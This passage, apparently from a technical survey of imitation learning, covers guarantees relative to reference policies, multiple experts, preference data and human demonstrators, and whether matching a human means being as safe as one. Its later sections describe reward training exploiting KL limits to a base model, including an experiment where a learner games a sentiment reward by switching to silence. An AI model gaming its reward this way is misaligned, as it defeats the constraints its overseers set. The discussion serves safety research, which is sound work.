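On the two roads, the learner scores 15 points less than the reference and D is zero, so the left side is 7.5. The right side is also 7.5 in the limit. At the junction, the best choice is worth 95 if the expert continues and 80 if the learner does, an average of 87.5. LOLS has to make one choice for both cases and gets 80. Chang and colleagues note that such a gap can remain even when the class contains every policy.

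The bound limits only the weighted sum of the two regrets, which is weaker than limiting each. Suppose the reference scores 40 and the learner 60, and changing one decision would raise the learner to 80. With β = 0.5 the sum is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0, so the bound allows the learner to miss this 20-point improvement, but only because the learner already beats the reference by 20 points. If the reference is optimal, neither regret can be negative, so the bound limits both.

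Guaranteeing a small D regardless of the reference could take impractically many policy changes. Chang and colleagues prove that a method which changes one decision at a time may need on the order of 2^H changes to reach a locally optimal policy, which is about a million for 20 steps.

They tested LOLS on working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. The optimal reference always made the best available choice, the suboptimal one chose arbitrarily unless a good choice was obvious, and the bad one always chose arbitrarily. The table gives the percentage of words that the learner attached to the correct parent word:

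| Who finishes the sentence | Optimal reference | Suboptimal reference | Bad reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Either, with equal probability (LOLS) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

The last row doesn't involve the reference, so its spread of 0.7 points is presumably due to chance. LOLS lost almost nothing with an optimal reference and gained nearly 14 points with a bad one. Mixing does give worse results on some tasks. In labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, letting an optimal reference finish gave 95.6% accuracy, against 94.1% for LOLS.

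In these tests the algorithm could try every action on the same sentence, but a web page gets only one reaction from each visitor. For that case, Chang and colleagues give a variant whose average regret to the same mixture shrinks as the inverse cube root of the number of examples, apart from the error that the policy class makes unavoidable.

### The best of several experts

A learner with several experts can aim to combine their strengths. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, propose following whichever expert has the highest value in the current state. They prove that this policy never does worse than the best single expert.

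For example, a drive might have five decisions in a city and one on a highway. At each decision, the learner can do what expert A or expert B would do, and the next situation is the same either way. A earns 9 points per decision in the city and 25 on the highway, while B earns 4 and 42.

| Rule | City | Highway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A throughout | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Expert B throughout | 20 | 42 | 62 |
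| Expert with the highest remaining value | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| Best next action, looking one step ahead | 45 | 42 | 87 |

The third rule starts with A, which would earn 70 points to B's 62. After two decisions, A would earn another 52 points and B another 54, so the rule switches to B. It beats both experts, but it switches too early because it compares only what each expert would earn by driving the rest of the way alone.

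The fourth rule adds the reward for the next action to the value of the best expert from the next state. B will be available on the highway whatever happens in the city, so this rule takes A's actions until the highway. Cheng and colleagues choose it as their benchmark, partly because it can improve on a single expert, which the third rule would only copy. In other tasks the third rule can do better than the fourth.

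Their guarantee for the best of the learned policies is, on average,

J(learner) ≥ (value of the best expert at the start) + Δ − ε_class − estimation errors.

Δ is the gain from looking one step ahead, in the states the learner reaches, and it is never negative. In the example it is 17, so the first two terms add up to 87. ε_class is the part of Δ that no policy in the learner's class can obtain.

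The learner doesn't know the experts' values in advance, so the algorithm, MAMBA, estimates them. In each round, the learner plays up to a random step and a randomly chosen expert finishes the episode, which gives an observed score for that expert. The learner then plays a full episode and shifts towards actions that beat the best expert's estimated value. The estimates have to be good for all the experts, since an expert whose value is overestimated can be mistaken for the best. The parameter λ moves the method from one-step improvement, at λ = 0, to ordinary reinforcement learning, at λ = 1.

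Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks with partly trained experts. MAMBA learned faster than both reinforcement learning and a version of AggreVaTe that used only the best expert. Adding strictly weaker experts often helped further, but less on the more complex robots, where the same number of episodes had to cover more value estimates.

*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) criticizes MAMBA for needing a lot of data and being fragile when the experts are poor. It enlarges the set of experts so that the learner can also improve on its own policy. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm that competes with an approximate version of the third rule if the experts' values can be learned efficiently. The paper leaves open how much better than the experts the result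 will be.

### Any policy that the data cover

Developers often train language models on preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers to a prompt. The marks carry information about the reward, so the learner can compete with policies other than the reference policy that produced the answers. But the data contain little information about answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

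The coverage coefficient, C, measures this for each comparator. It is the average, over the answers that the comparator gives, of

comparator's probability for the answer / reference policy's probability for it.

If the reference policy gives answer A 90% of the time and B 10%, then C is 1 for the reference policy itself, 1.1 for a comparator that always gives A and 10 for one that always gives B. If the reference policy never gave B, C would be infinite for a comparator that did.

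For tasks with several steps, *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) uses the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the comparator visits a pair to how often the data does. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), getting within ε of the optimal policy takes at most on the order of S × H² × C / ε² samples, where S is the number of states. If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee more than the policy that produced the data achieves.

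Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a bound for preference data that holds for any comparator:

J(comparator) − J(learner) ≤ constant × √(C × ln(K/δ) / n),

where K is the number of policies in the class and n the number of comparisons. The class must contain the best policy under the method's own penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 15, times a factor that the theorem leaves unspecified. Ignoring that factor, a million policies, a million comparisons and δ = 5% give a bound of 0.06 for C = 1, 0.19 for C = 10 and 0.61 for C = 100. A comparator that scores 0.8 with C = 10 therefore guarantees the learner 0.61, while a better one that scores 0.9 with C = 100 guarantees only 0.29.

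To get this bound, the developer must set the penalty's strength for a particular C. A setting that doesn't depend on C gives a bound proportional to C instead of √C. That weaker bound is 0.61 for C = 10 and useless for C = 100.

χPO changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train on preferences. DPO penalizes departures from the reference policy by their KL divergence. When this penalty is weak, the best policy under it can multiply an answer's probability by up to about 22,000, compared with about 11 under χPO's penalty at the same strength. An error in the estimated reward could thus turn an answer with a probability of one in 20,000 into the most likely one under DPO. DPO's guarantee therefore depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even if the comparator is well covered. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the χPO guarantee to preference labels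 that are corrupted or altered to protect privacy.

Generating new answers during training also helps. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs data that cover every policy, while a method that fits a reward model and then samples its own answers needs data that cover only policies near the reference. The second method can measure how far it has moved from the reference on the answers it now gives, whereas DPO uses only recorded answers. Their hybrid, HyPO, adds such samples to DPO and outperformed it at summarizing posts and on general chat tests.

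### When the learner can check new answers

If a program can check answers, the simplest way to improve on a model is Best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the regret of Best-of-N to a comparator is on the order of the share of the comparator's answers that the comparator gives at least N times as often as the model does. If that share is 2% at N = 1,000, generating about a thousand answers per prompt brings the model to within roughly 2 points of the comparator.

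Chen and colleagues also prove that behavior cloning with log loss can achieve good coverage before its log loss is low. In their experiments on finding paths through graphs, the KL divergence from the data grew in proportion to answer length, but coverage didn't get worse. An imperfect imitator can therefore be a good starting point for training with rewards.

That training can still lose the advantage. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure a model's coverage by the average number of attempts it needs to produce an optimal answer. They construct a task where this number is at most 6 at the start, yet the number of steps needed by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Average reward rises throughout, but the optimal answer first becomes extremely rare, leaving the model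 almost nothing to learn from. Penalizing departures from the original model doesn't prevent this, but penalizing departures from a recent version of the model, and repeatedly updating that version, does for a simple class of models.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, any method that sees only a score for the final answer needs exponentially many scores to improve much on the base model, the model before this training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the largest gain in reward possible for a given KL divergence from the base model, and gives a way to predict that gain from the base model's answers alone.

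### A crowd whose errors cancel

A learner can sometimes beat every demonstrator without seeing any rewards. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on the written moves of human chess games from Lichess.org. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models were not given the board or the players' ratings. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

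The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how the model picks a move. At temperature 1, it picks each move with the probability it predicts for a player, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not exceed its limit of 1500.

Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it always plays the best move, because no other move is as common. This works like a majority vote, even with a single player, if that player's errors are random. But if 60% of the players choose the same bad move, the low-temperature model chooses it every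 time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary for an imitator to outscore the best player in their setting, where all the players face the same positions equally often. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator's score is the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

The vote also explains how the model can beat its demonstrators without rewards. In place of rewards, it relies on the assumption that the most common move is a good one. If blunders were rewarded, the same model would do worse than the players.

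In the 1000 model's games, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by only 2.2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from avoiding blunders at a few important moments. They suggest that the 1500 model didn't improve because stronger players' moves are less varied. Moves were least varied in its data, though this comparison covers only common positions in three datasets. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

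In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two further ways a model can outperform the experts it imitates, using simulated experts who wrote about made-up facts. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors on the rest, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% correctly through the same voting effect. When experts instead wrote more often about subjects they knew, the model became almost perfect with enough experts, even if each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. This can work even if non-experts share a misconception, as long as those who know the truth write about the subject often enough.

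The last test required the model to combine two facts when no single expert knew both. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. Combining knowledge this way goes beyond removing errors, but it worked much less reliably.

### Requirements and promises

| Comparator | What the learner needs | What the guarantee promises |
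|---|---|---|
| Reference policy and the learner's own one-step deviations | Scores for finished episodes, and a reference that can take over at any step | A limit on the weighted sum of the two regrets |
| Best of several experts in each state | Observed rewards, experts that can take over, and accurate estimates of their values | At least the best expert's value at the start, plus any gain from looking one step ahead, minus class and estimation errors |
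| Any policy that the data cover | Preferences between recorded answers, and a class that contains the best policy under the penalty | A regret that grows with √C and shrinks with √n |
| Best member of a crowd | Varied demonstrators whose most common choice is usually right, and a low temperature | A higher score than any member, given unlimited data, but by no stated margin |

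## What changes when the expert is a human being?

The bounds assume that the expert follows one fixed policy, uses the same information as the learner, and can say what to do in any situation. A planning program comes close to meeting these assumptions, but a person usually doesn't.

### People differ

When several people supply demonstrations, J(expert) becomes an average over people and occasions. If three drivers score 90, 80 and 40, a learner with zero regret scores 70, which is 20 points below the best driver.

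A learner that copies people's choices one at a time may do worse than the average person it copies. Suppose a form has ten date fields and is valid only if all ten use the same order. Half the clerks always write the day first and half always write the month first, so every clerk's forms are valid. A learner that sees one field at a time and copies the observed frequencies perfectly picks each order half the time, so only about one form in 512 is valid. A learner that also sees the earlier fields can continue in the order it started with.

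Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, found a similar pattern with simulated robot arms. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task, and six operators of mixed ability together recorded 300. On a task where the robot places a square nut on a rod, behavior cloning succeeded 78.7% of the time with the single operator's recordings, but only 52.7% with the six operators'. A network with memory of earlier observations narrowed the gap, succeeding 84.0% of the time with the single operator's recordings and 78.0% with the six operators'.

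The operators' skill also mattered. Plain cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time when trained on 100 recordings from the two most experienced of the six operators, and 22.0% of the time when trained on 100 from the two least experienced. Adding the weaker recordings to the stronger ones lowered plain cloning's success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of the network with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%.

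Mandlekar and colleagues also used recordings from partly trained programs. On a can-moving task, an algorithm that learns from recorded rewards beat plain cloning on the programs' recordings, 75.3% to 64.7%, but lost on the six operators' recordings, 62.7% to 86.0%. The programs' recordings mixed good and poor versions of the same program, so this isn't a clean comparison of people with machines. Zeng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the expert. Policies that saw two camera frames and learned from human recordings often hovered over a table leg, repeatedly lining up without grasping it.

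A mixed group of demonstrators also weakens the bound for cloning. Even if each person always acts the same way in the same situation, a learner that can't tell them apart is in effect imitating one expert who randomises. With a total reward of at most 100, a million policies and 10,000 recordings, the worst-case bound of Foster and colleagues rises from about 0.14 points to 3.7, ignoring constants. The bound also assumes that every recording comes from the same distribution. If people improve with practice or tire during a session, the average over their recordings may not describe how they will perform next time.

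### What the recording leaves out

People act on things a recording may not contain, such as a sound, a memory or an instruction. Weihs, Jain and colleagues call the resulting difference between teacher and learner the imitation gap (*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, 2020).

In a version of their example, a player chooses one of four doors. The first needs a code and is worth 1 point. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two are worth −2 points each, assigned at random in every episode. A human demonstrator knows where the good door is and always opens it. The recordings don't contain this knowledge, so they show only that the human opens each of the three doors equally often.

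| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human who knows the good door | 2 |
| Best policy without that knowledge, which enters the code | 1 |
| Perfect copy of the observed frequencies | −0.67 |

The copy's regret relative to the human is 2.67 points, of which only 1 is unavoidable. More recordings won't reduce it, because the total variation distance between the human's recorded choices and the copy's is already zero. But a bound on regret has to use the distance between complete episodes, which include the position of the good door. That distance is 2/3, and multiplying it by the 4-point range of rewards gives exactly the 2.67 points lost.

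If the human acts on information the learner lacks, the problem is misspecified, since no policy that uses only the learner's inputs can equal the human's. Weihs and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator averages the teacher's action probabilities over all the situations that look the same to the learner.

Corrections don't necessarily close the gap. In another of their examples, the learner starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. Suppose each end is 10 steps away, the teacher knows where the goal is, and the learner can see only one step ahead. Until the learner sees an end, the teacher's corrections point left in half the episodes and right in the rest. A perfect imitator therefore wanders at random and takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal, while the teacher takes 10. A learner that walked to one end, and turned back if the goal wasn't there, would take 19 on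 average. The term that grows in DAgger's bound is ε_N, because no policy can agree with the teacher more than half the time before it sees an end.

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, trains a second imitator to detect where the learner's observations are enough to predict the teacher's action. The learner imitates the teacher in those situations and learns from rewards in the others. This worked better than imitation or reinforcement learning alone on a range of simulated tasks, but it requires a reward the learner can observe.

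### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Giving the learner more information can also make it perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program learns to brake when the light is on.

Suppose the program makes ten decisions a second and the human driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds. The rule "brake if the brake light is on" is wrong only when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops, which is 2 decisions in 600, or an error rate of 0.33%. But a program that follows this rule will never start to brake. The H²ε bound does not rule out this failure, because with H = 600 and ε = 2/600 it comes to 1,200 points, and the learner can lose at most 600 in an episode.

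The problem becomes visible when we count whole episodes, because the rule disagrees with the driver in every minute that includes braking. If the policy class contained the driver's actual policy, that policy would have a lower log loss than the rule after a few recordings. In practice, the class may not contain it, or the light may be much easier to learn from than the pedestrians.

De Haan and colleagues cite results from a driving simulator based on a video game. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. Their own tests used computer-generated demonstrations, so the problem isn't specific to human experts. But a person often knows which things matter without recording that knowledge. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), someone teaches a robot to make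 coffee while a bowl always sits next to the cup. The person knows the bowl is irrelevant, but the robot may learn to locate the cup by looking for the bowl.

De Haan and colleagues train a network that can ignore any subset of its inputs, then use rewards or expert answers to learn which inputs it should use. But the problem has persisted. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several versions of it, such as policies that keep repeating their previous action, and finds that each has needed its own fix or costly questions to an expert. It also describes a case where the shortcut is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data removes it.

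A learner with memory can use earlier observations to work out what a human demonstrator is doing, but those observations also expose it to more misleading clues. Zeng and colleagues cite causal confusion as the reason most robot policies use only one or two frames, though their own policies did better with more.

### Labels from a person who is only watching

DAgger requires a person to say what they would do in situations they might never have got into, while someone or something else is in control. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a group. Policies learned from 60 remote-control demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time. In the other condition, the students gave 20 demonstrations, then watched 40 of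 the robot's attempts at half speed and used a mouse to mark what it should have done. Those policies succeeded about 40% of the time.

Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own remote-control actions with the mouse. Their mouse actions correlated with the originals at 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it, so a person labeling actions is in effect a different expert from the same person controlling the arm.

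Suppose a person's labels differ from what they would do in control in 5% of the situations that the learner reaches. DAgger's main term, for regret to the person in control, then grows from μHε_N to

μH × (ε_N + 0.05).

With μ = 2 and H = 100, the wrong labels add 10 points out of 100. If the errors are systematic, more labels of the same kind won't remove those 10 points. Random errors are less serious. When Laskey and colleagues replaced 30% of a simulated supervisor's labels with random ones, the learner still reached the supervisor's level but needed more data.

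Bad labels may not explain the whole difference between 60% and 40%, because the robot's own attempts also led to situations that called for more complicated movements, such as backing up, which are harder to learn. In simulated grid worlds with a perfect supervisor, labelling the learner's attempts worked better than demonstrations for a linear policy and equally well for a more flexible one.

### Letting the person take over

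Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, give the person full control during corrections. They argue that people need to see and feel how a car responds in order to steer well. If their commands have no effect, or control switches back and forth at random, they may overcorrect. HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, works as follows:

1. The learner drives while a person watches.
2. When the person judges the situation unsafe, they take over and steer back to safety.
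3. The algorithm records the person's actions until they hand control back.
4. It adds these actions to the earlier data, retrains the learner and starts again.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavior cloning on a road with parked cars. Each method started from the same 10,000 recorded actions and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had more control, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels got worse.

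The original DAgger theorem doesn't carry over directly to HG-DAgger. ε_N is an average over all the situations the learner reaches, but HG-DAgger has labels only for those in which the person is in control. The method therefore depends on the person noticing every serious mistake in time, and Kelly and colleagues say it isn't suitable where people can't react quickly.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that people sometimes reacted too late or waited to see whether the car would recover. A driver who takes over just before the car hits a tree shows the learner how to avoid trees, but not how to stay on the road. To measure the effect of delay, Zhu et al. had a simulated expert correct a simulated humanoid robot, with the same amount of data each time. HG-DAgger's reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and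 3,343 with long ones.

Their own method asks the person to rate on a four-point scale how late each takeover was, then uses the ratings to infer which of the preceding actions were bad. On a simulated highway, with a human expert, the resulting policy travelled an average of 928 units before the episode ended, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, it crashed or left the road somewhat less often but didn't complete more turns. Ordinary drivers may be an even harder case, since *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) warns against expecting them to intervene consistently.

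A person's corrections can also be poor. In *Q-OIL* (2026), Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. People tended to take over when progress had stalled, not after a single bad action. Their corrections scored lower than ordinary human demonstrations on a value function that the researchers had trained for each task. A learner that copied the corrections perfectly would therefore match how well the person corrects the robot, which may be worse than how well the same person demonstrates the task.

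Q-OIL treats human corrections as hints and aims mainly to maximize reward, so the human is no longer the comparator. The learner trains on the task's own reward and gets a small bonus for actions that a person took during a correction. The bonus matters less as people intervene less. In tests with four people on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL worked better than HG-DAgger and the other methods Teegavarapu and colleagues tried. They also used it to improve a real two-armed robot's ability to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket. The robot succeeded in half of 30 attempts with Q-OIL and in none with the strongest alternative.

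A person who takes over from a robot to correct it still doesn't reveal what they know or remember. Zeng and colleagues gave three rounds of HG-DAgger corrections to a policy that had learned from a scripted expert with human-like pauses. The corrections fixed errors such as missed insertions, but the robot still got stuck lining up the same part over and over. The corrections contained the same unexplained pauses as the demonstrations.

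### Good enough by whose standards?

People often settle for a result they find acceptable, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues apply this idea to demonstrations in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025). A beginner at a spacecraft game may be happy with a slow, jerky landing but expect more after some practice. The learner has to meet these standards without knowing them.

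A learner can match the demonstrator's average and still fail to do what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose a player makes two landings, one 2 metres from the target with a spin of 6, the other 6 metres away with a spin of 2. A learner that always lands 4 metres away with a spin of 4 has the same averages, so its regret relative to the player is zero for any fixed weights on distance and spin. But if the player cared about distance on the first landing and spin on the second, neither of the learner's landings would be good enough. A landing 2 metres away with a spin of 2 would be acceptable both times.

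Shah and colleagues therefore train the learner to do at least as well as each demonstration on every feature, preferably by a margin. They assume that the demonstrator's standards depend only on these features and that less of each is never worse. If the feature totals that the learner can achieve form a convex set, the share of new demonstrations whose standards it meets is, on average, at least

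1 − s/N,

where N is the number of demonstrations and s the number that the learner fails to beat by the margin on at least one feature. With 100 demonstrations and 30 such failures, that is 70%. This guarantee replaces regret to a single average with a separate standard for each demonstration.

The method was tested on recordings of non-expert players in a lunar-landing game. The players averaged 173 points on held-out recordings. The main version of the method averaged 193, and behavior cloning averaged −75. Four other versions of the method scored between −487 and 6, so the result depends heavily on the details of training.

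Even a skilled human can be a weak comparator if the learner is already better. Suppose a model scores 90 on a task and a skilled human scores 80, so the model's regret to the human is −10. A guarantee that the model will score at most 2 points below the human is of little use here, because it would still hold if the model's score fell to 78. Training the model to imitate the human perfectly would lower its score by 10 points. On other tasks the human is still a demanding comparator. For example, the robot got the bottle into the backpack only half the time.

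## Does doing as well as a human mean being as safe as a human?

A learner can match a human's average score and still cause far more disasters. Suppose a human scores 80 in ordinary episodes and, once in a million episodes, causes a disaster and scores 0. A learner that scores 81 in ordinary episodes but causes a disaster once in a hundred episodes averages about 80.2. Its regret relative to the human is slightly negative, even though it causes 10,000 times as many disasters. A guarantee that the learner behaves like the human is stronger because it limits the probability of every event, but that limit can be far too loose for rare events.

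### One disaster in a million

Total variation distance limits how far the human's and the learner's probabilities of any event can differ, including a disaster, so

learner's disaster rate ≤ human's disaster rate + total variation distance.

If the human causes a disaster in one episode in a million and the distance between the learner and the human is 0.01, the learner may cause a disaster in up to about one episode in a hundred. A learner that copied the human perfectly except for an extra disaster in 1% of episodes would reach this limit.

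Squared Hellinger distance, D², gives a tighter limit. It is a sum over all episodes, and sorting the episodes into two groups, with and without a disaster, can't make it larger. Therefore

(√learner's rate − √human's rate)² ≤ D², which gives learner's rate ≤ (√human's rate + D)².

If D² is 0.0001, then D is 0.01 and the limit is (0.001 + 0.01)², or about 1.2 in 10,000. That is about 1/80 of the limit from total variation, but still 121 times the human's rate.

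Guaranteeing at most twice the human's rate would require a total variation distance of at most one in a million, or a D² of about 1.7 in 10 million. Reaching that D² takes about 196 million recordings under the behavior cloning bound with a million policies and 95% confidence, compared with 336,000 for a D² of 0.0001. If the human always acts the same way in the same situation, about 34 million are enough. These figures assume that the policy class contains the human's policy.

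The numbers are so large because dangerous situations are rare. If a child runs into the road once in 100,000 drives, there is only a 10% chance that 10,000 recordings include such a drive. Testing has the same problem. After 10,000 test drives without a disaster, a developer can be 95% confident only that disasters occur on fewer than 3 in 10,000 drives.

Even the human's disaster rate may be too high for a widely used system. At this rate, a person who drives 1,000 times a year would cause a disaster once in a thousand years on average, while software that drives a million times a day would average one every day.

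### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

A learner can reduce the risk in unfamiliar situations by letting the human act. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this in tasks that never restart. It considers many possible models of the human and follows these steps each time it has to act:

1. Weight each model by its initial plausibility and by how well it predicted the human's past choices.
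2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
3. For each action, take the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
4. Pick an action with these probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, use the rest of the probability to ask the human to act.

Suppose one kept model assigns a probability of 90% to braking and 10% to swerving, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator then brakes 60% of the time, swerves 10% and asks 30%.

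Cohen and colleagues tried this on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't fit their tastes. With about half a million possible models of the agent, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the clients' requests. No client left in any of 20 runs.

If one of the models is the human's actual policy and has initial weight w, then

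expected sum over all steps of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of actions. The imitator may go on asking forever, but it does so more and more rarely. With A = 2, w = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the right side is 120,000. This limits the expected number of requests to about half of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event is unlikely under the imitator if it is unlikely enough under the human. The proof requires the human's actual policy to stay among the kept models, and the environment to respond in the same way whoever chose the action. The resulting upper limit on the event's probability under the imitator falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer under the human. With the numbers above and a single step, the limit is 28 for an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the human, which is uninformative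 because no probability exceeds 1. The limit drops below 1 only for events that the human would cause less than about twice in 10²² tries.

The algorithm implies a more useful limit when the imitator seldom asks. As long as the human's actual policy is among the kept models, step 3 never gives an action more probability than the human does. When the imitator asks, the human acts, so an action's total probability is at most (1 + probability of asking) times its probability under the human. If the probability of asking never exceeds 1% in an episode of 100 steps, a disaster is at most 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times as likely as it would be with the human acting alone.

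But the actual policy may drop out of the kept models with probability up to α/w. To keep this below one in a million with w = 0.5, α must be below 5 in 10 million. The bound on asking then guarantees nothing until about 10²¹ steps. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly, so it is often unrealistic to assume that one of the models is correct.

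### Choosing from the human's better plans

An imitator copies the human's mediocre plans along with the good ones. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, aims for higher scores but still limits harm. It ranks the plans the human might choose by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each by the human's probability of choosing it. If the scores of the human's plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 99.5.

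The quantilizer never picks plans outside the top fraction q, and it picks plans inside it 1/q times as often as the human does. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the human's. With q = 0.01, a disaster that the human has a one-in-a-million chance of causing in each episode has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance under the quantilizer. The limit holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, however large the harm can be. If the human causes $1 of damage per episode on average, the quantilizer causes at most $100 on average, even if all the damage comes from extremely rare accidents that cost a billion dollars each.

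The factor of 100 applies to each choice. If a quantilizer chooses one plan for the whole episode, the factor applies once, but if it chooses every action separately, it can multiply the probability of a sequence by 100 at every step. Suppose a disaster follows from three actions in a row and the human takes each 1% of the time, so the human causes the disaster once in a million episodes. If each action ranks in the top 1%, the quantilizer causes it every time. To keep the total factor at 100 over 100 steps, q would have to be about 0.955 at each step, so the quantilizer could discard only the worst 4.5% of actions.

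### Staying close to a model of the human

The quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the distribution it draws from. In practice this is usually a learned model of the human, because nobody knows a human's exact probabilities. Language model developers face the same problem when they train on rewards and penalize KL divergence from a base model that imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a model can be a much weaker constraint than staying close to the human.

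Suppose a human never presses a certain button, and a model of the human presses it 0.5% of the time. The model is a good imitation by the usual measure, since the human's KL divergence from the model is 0.005. A policy that always presses the button has a divergence of 5.3 from the model but an infinite divergence from the human. If pressing the button earns a high reward, a learner allowed a KL divergence of up to 5.3 from the model can press it every time.

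An imitator gives some probability to actions the human would never take, because its data can't rule them out. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the human and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each model, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximises reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the alternative has about a millionth of the original's weight. A learner can then switch to maximising reward after the event with a KL divergence from the imitator of only about 14 nats, however long it runs afterwards.

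More data about the human doesn't fix this. The bound on the KL divergence depends on the amount of data only because simple events that have never happened become harder to find as the data grows, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

An experiment also tested whether a real language model has this weakness. The Mixtral base model wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and the learner wrote the teacher's. The learner was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies and had a KL budget of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, so the learner used most of its budget to switch to silence, and staying silent then used little more. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over the learner's 85% of the time for a budget of 10 and 89% for a budget of 20.

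A budget of 10 allows a policy that the base model would follow about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer students with silence, so the learner was probably further from the human data than from the model. The experiment supports the idea that reward training can exploit simple behavior that an imitator hasn't ruled out. But silence is a mild failure, and today's systems are too weak to show the failure that the theorem describes.

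One proposed remedy is to limit the policy's KL divergence from the deferring imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. That imitator gives no action more probability than the human does, provided the models it retains include the human's actual policy. A policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then also within that limit of the human. The learner has to ask for help when no action satisfies the limit. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

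Even staying close to the real human protects only against things the human would never do. If KL divergence from the human is limited to 10 nats, a learner could still raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 76%, and a limit of 0.1 nats would still allow 1.2%. Limiting total variation distance is worse, because the learner can shift as much probability as the limit allows to the highest-reward action, even if the human never takes it.

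### Asking a mentor near irreversible mistakes

A learner can also pursue reward more freely and turn to a human only where a mistake might be permanent. No learner can avoid traps in every environment by itself, so the following methods let a human, called an advisor or mentor in the papers, choose the action in such cases. N is the number of steps the learner acts or plans ahead, and d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

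| Source | Comparator | Total regret | Steps with human help |
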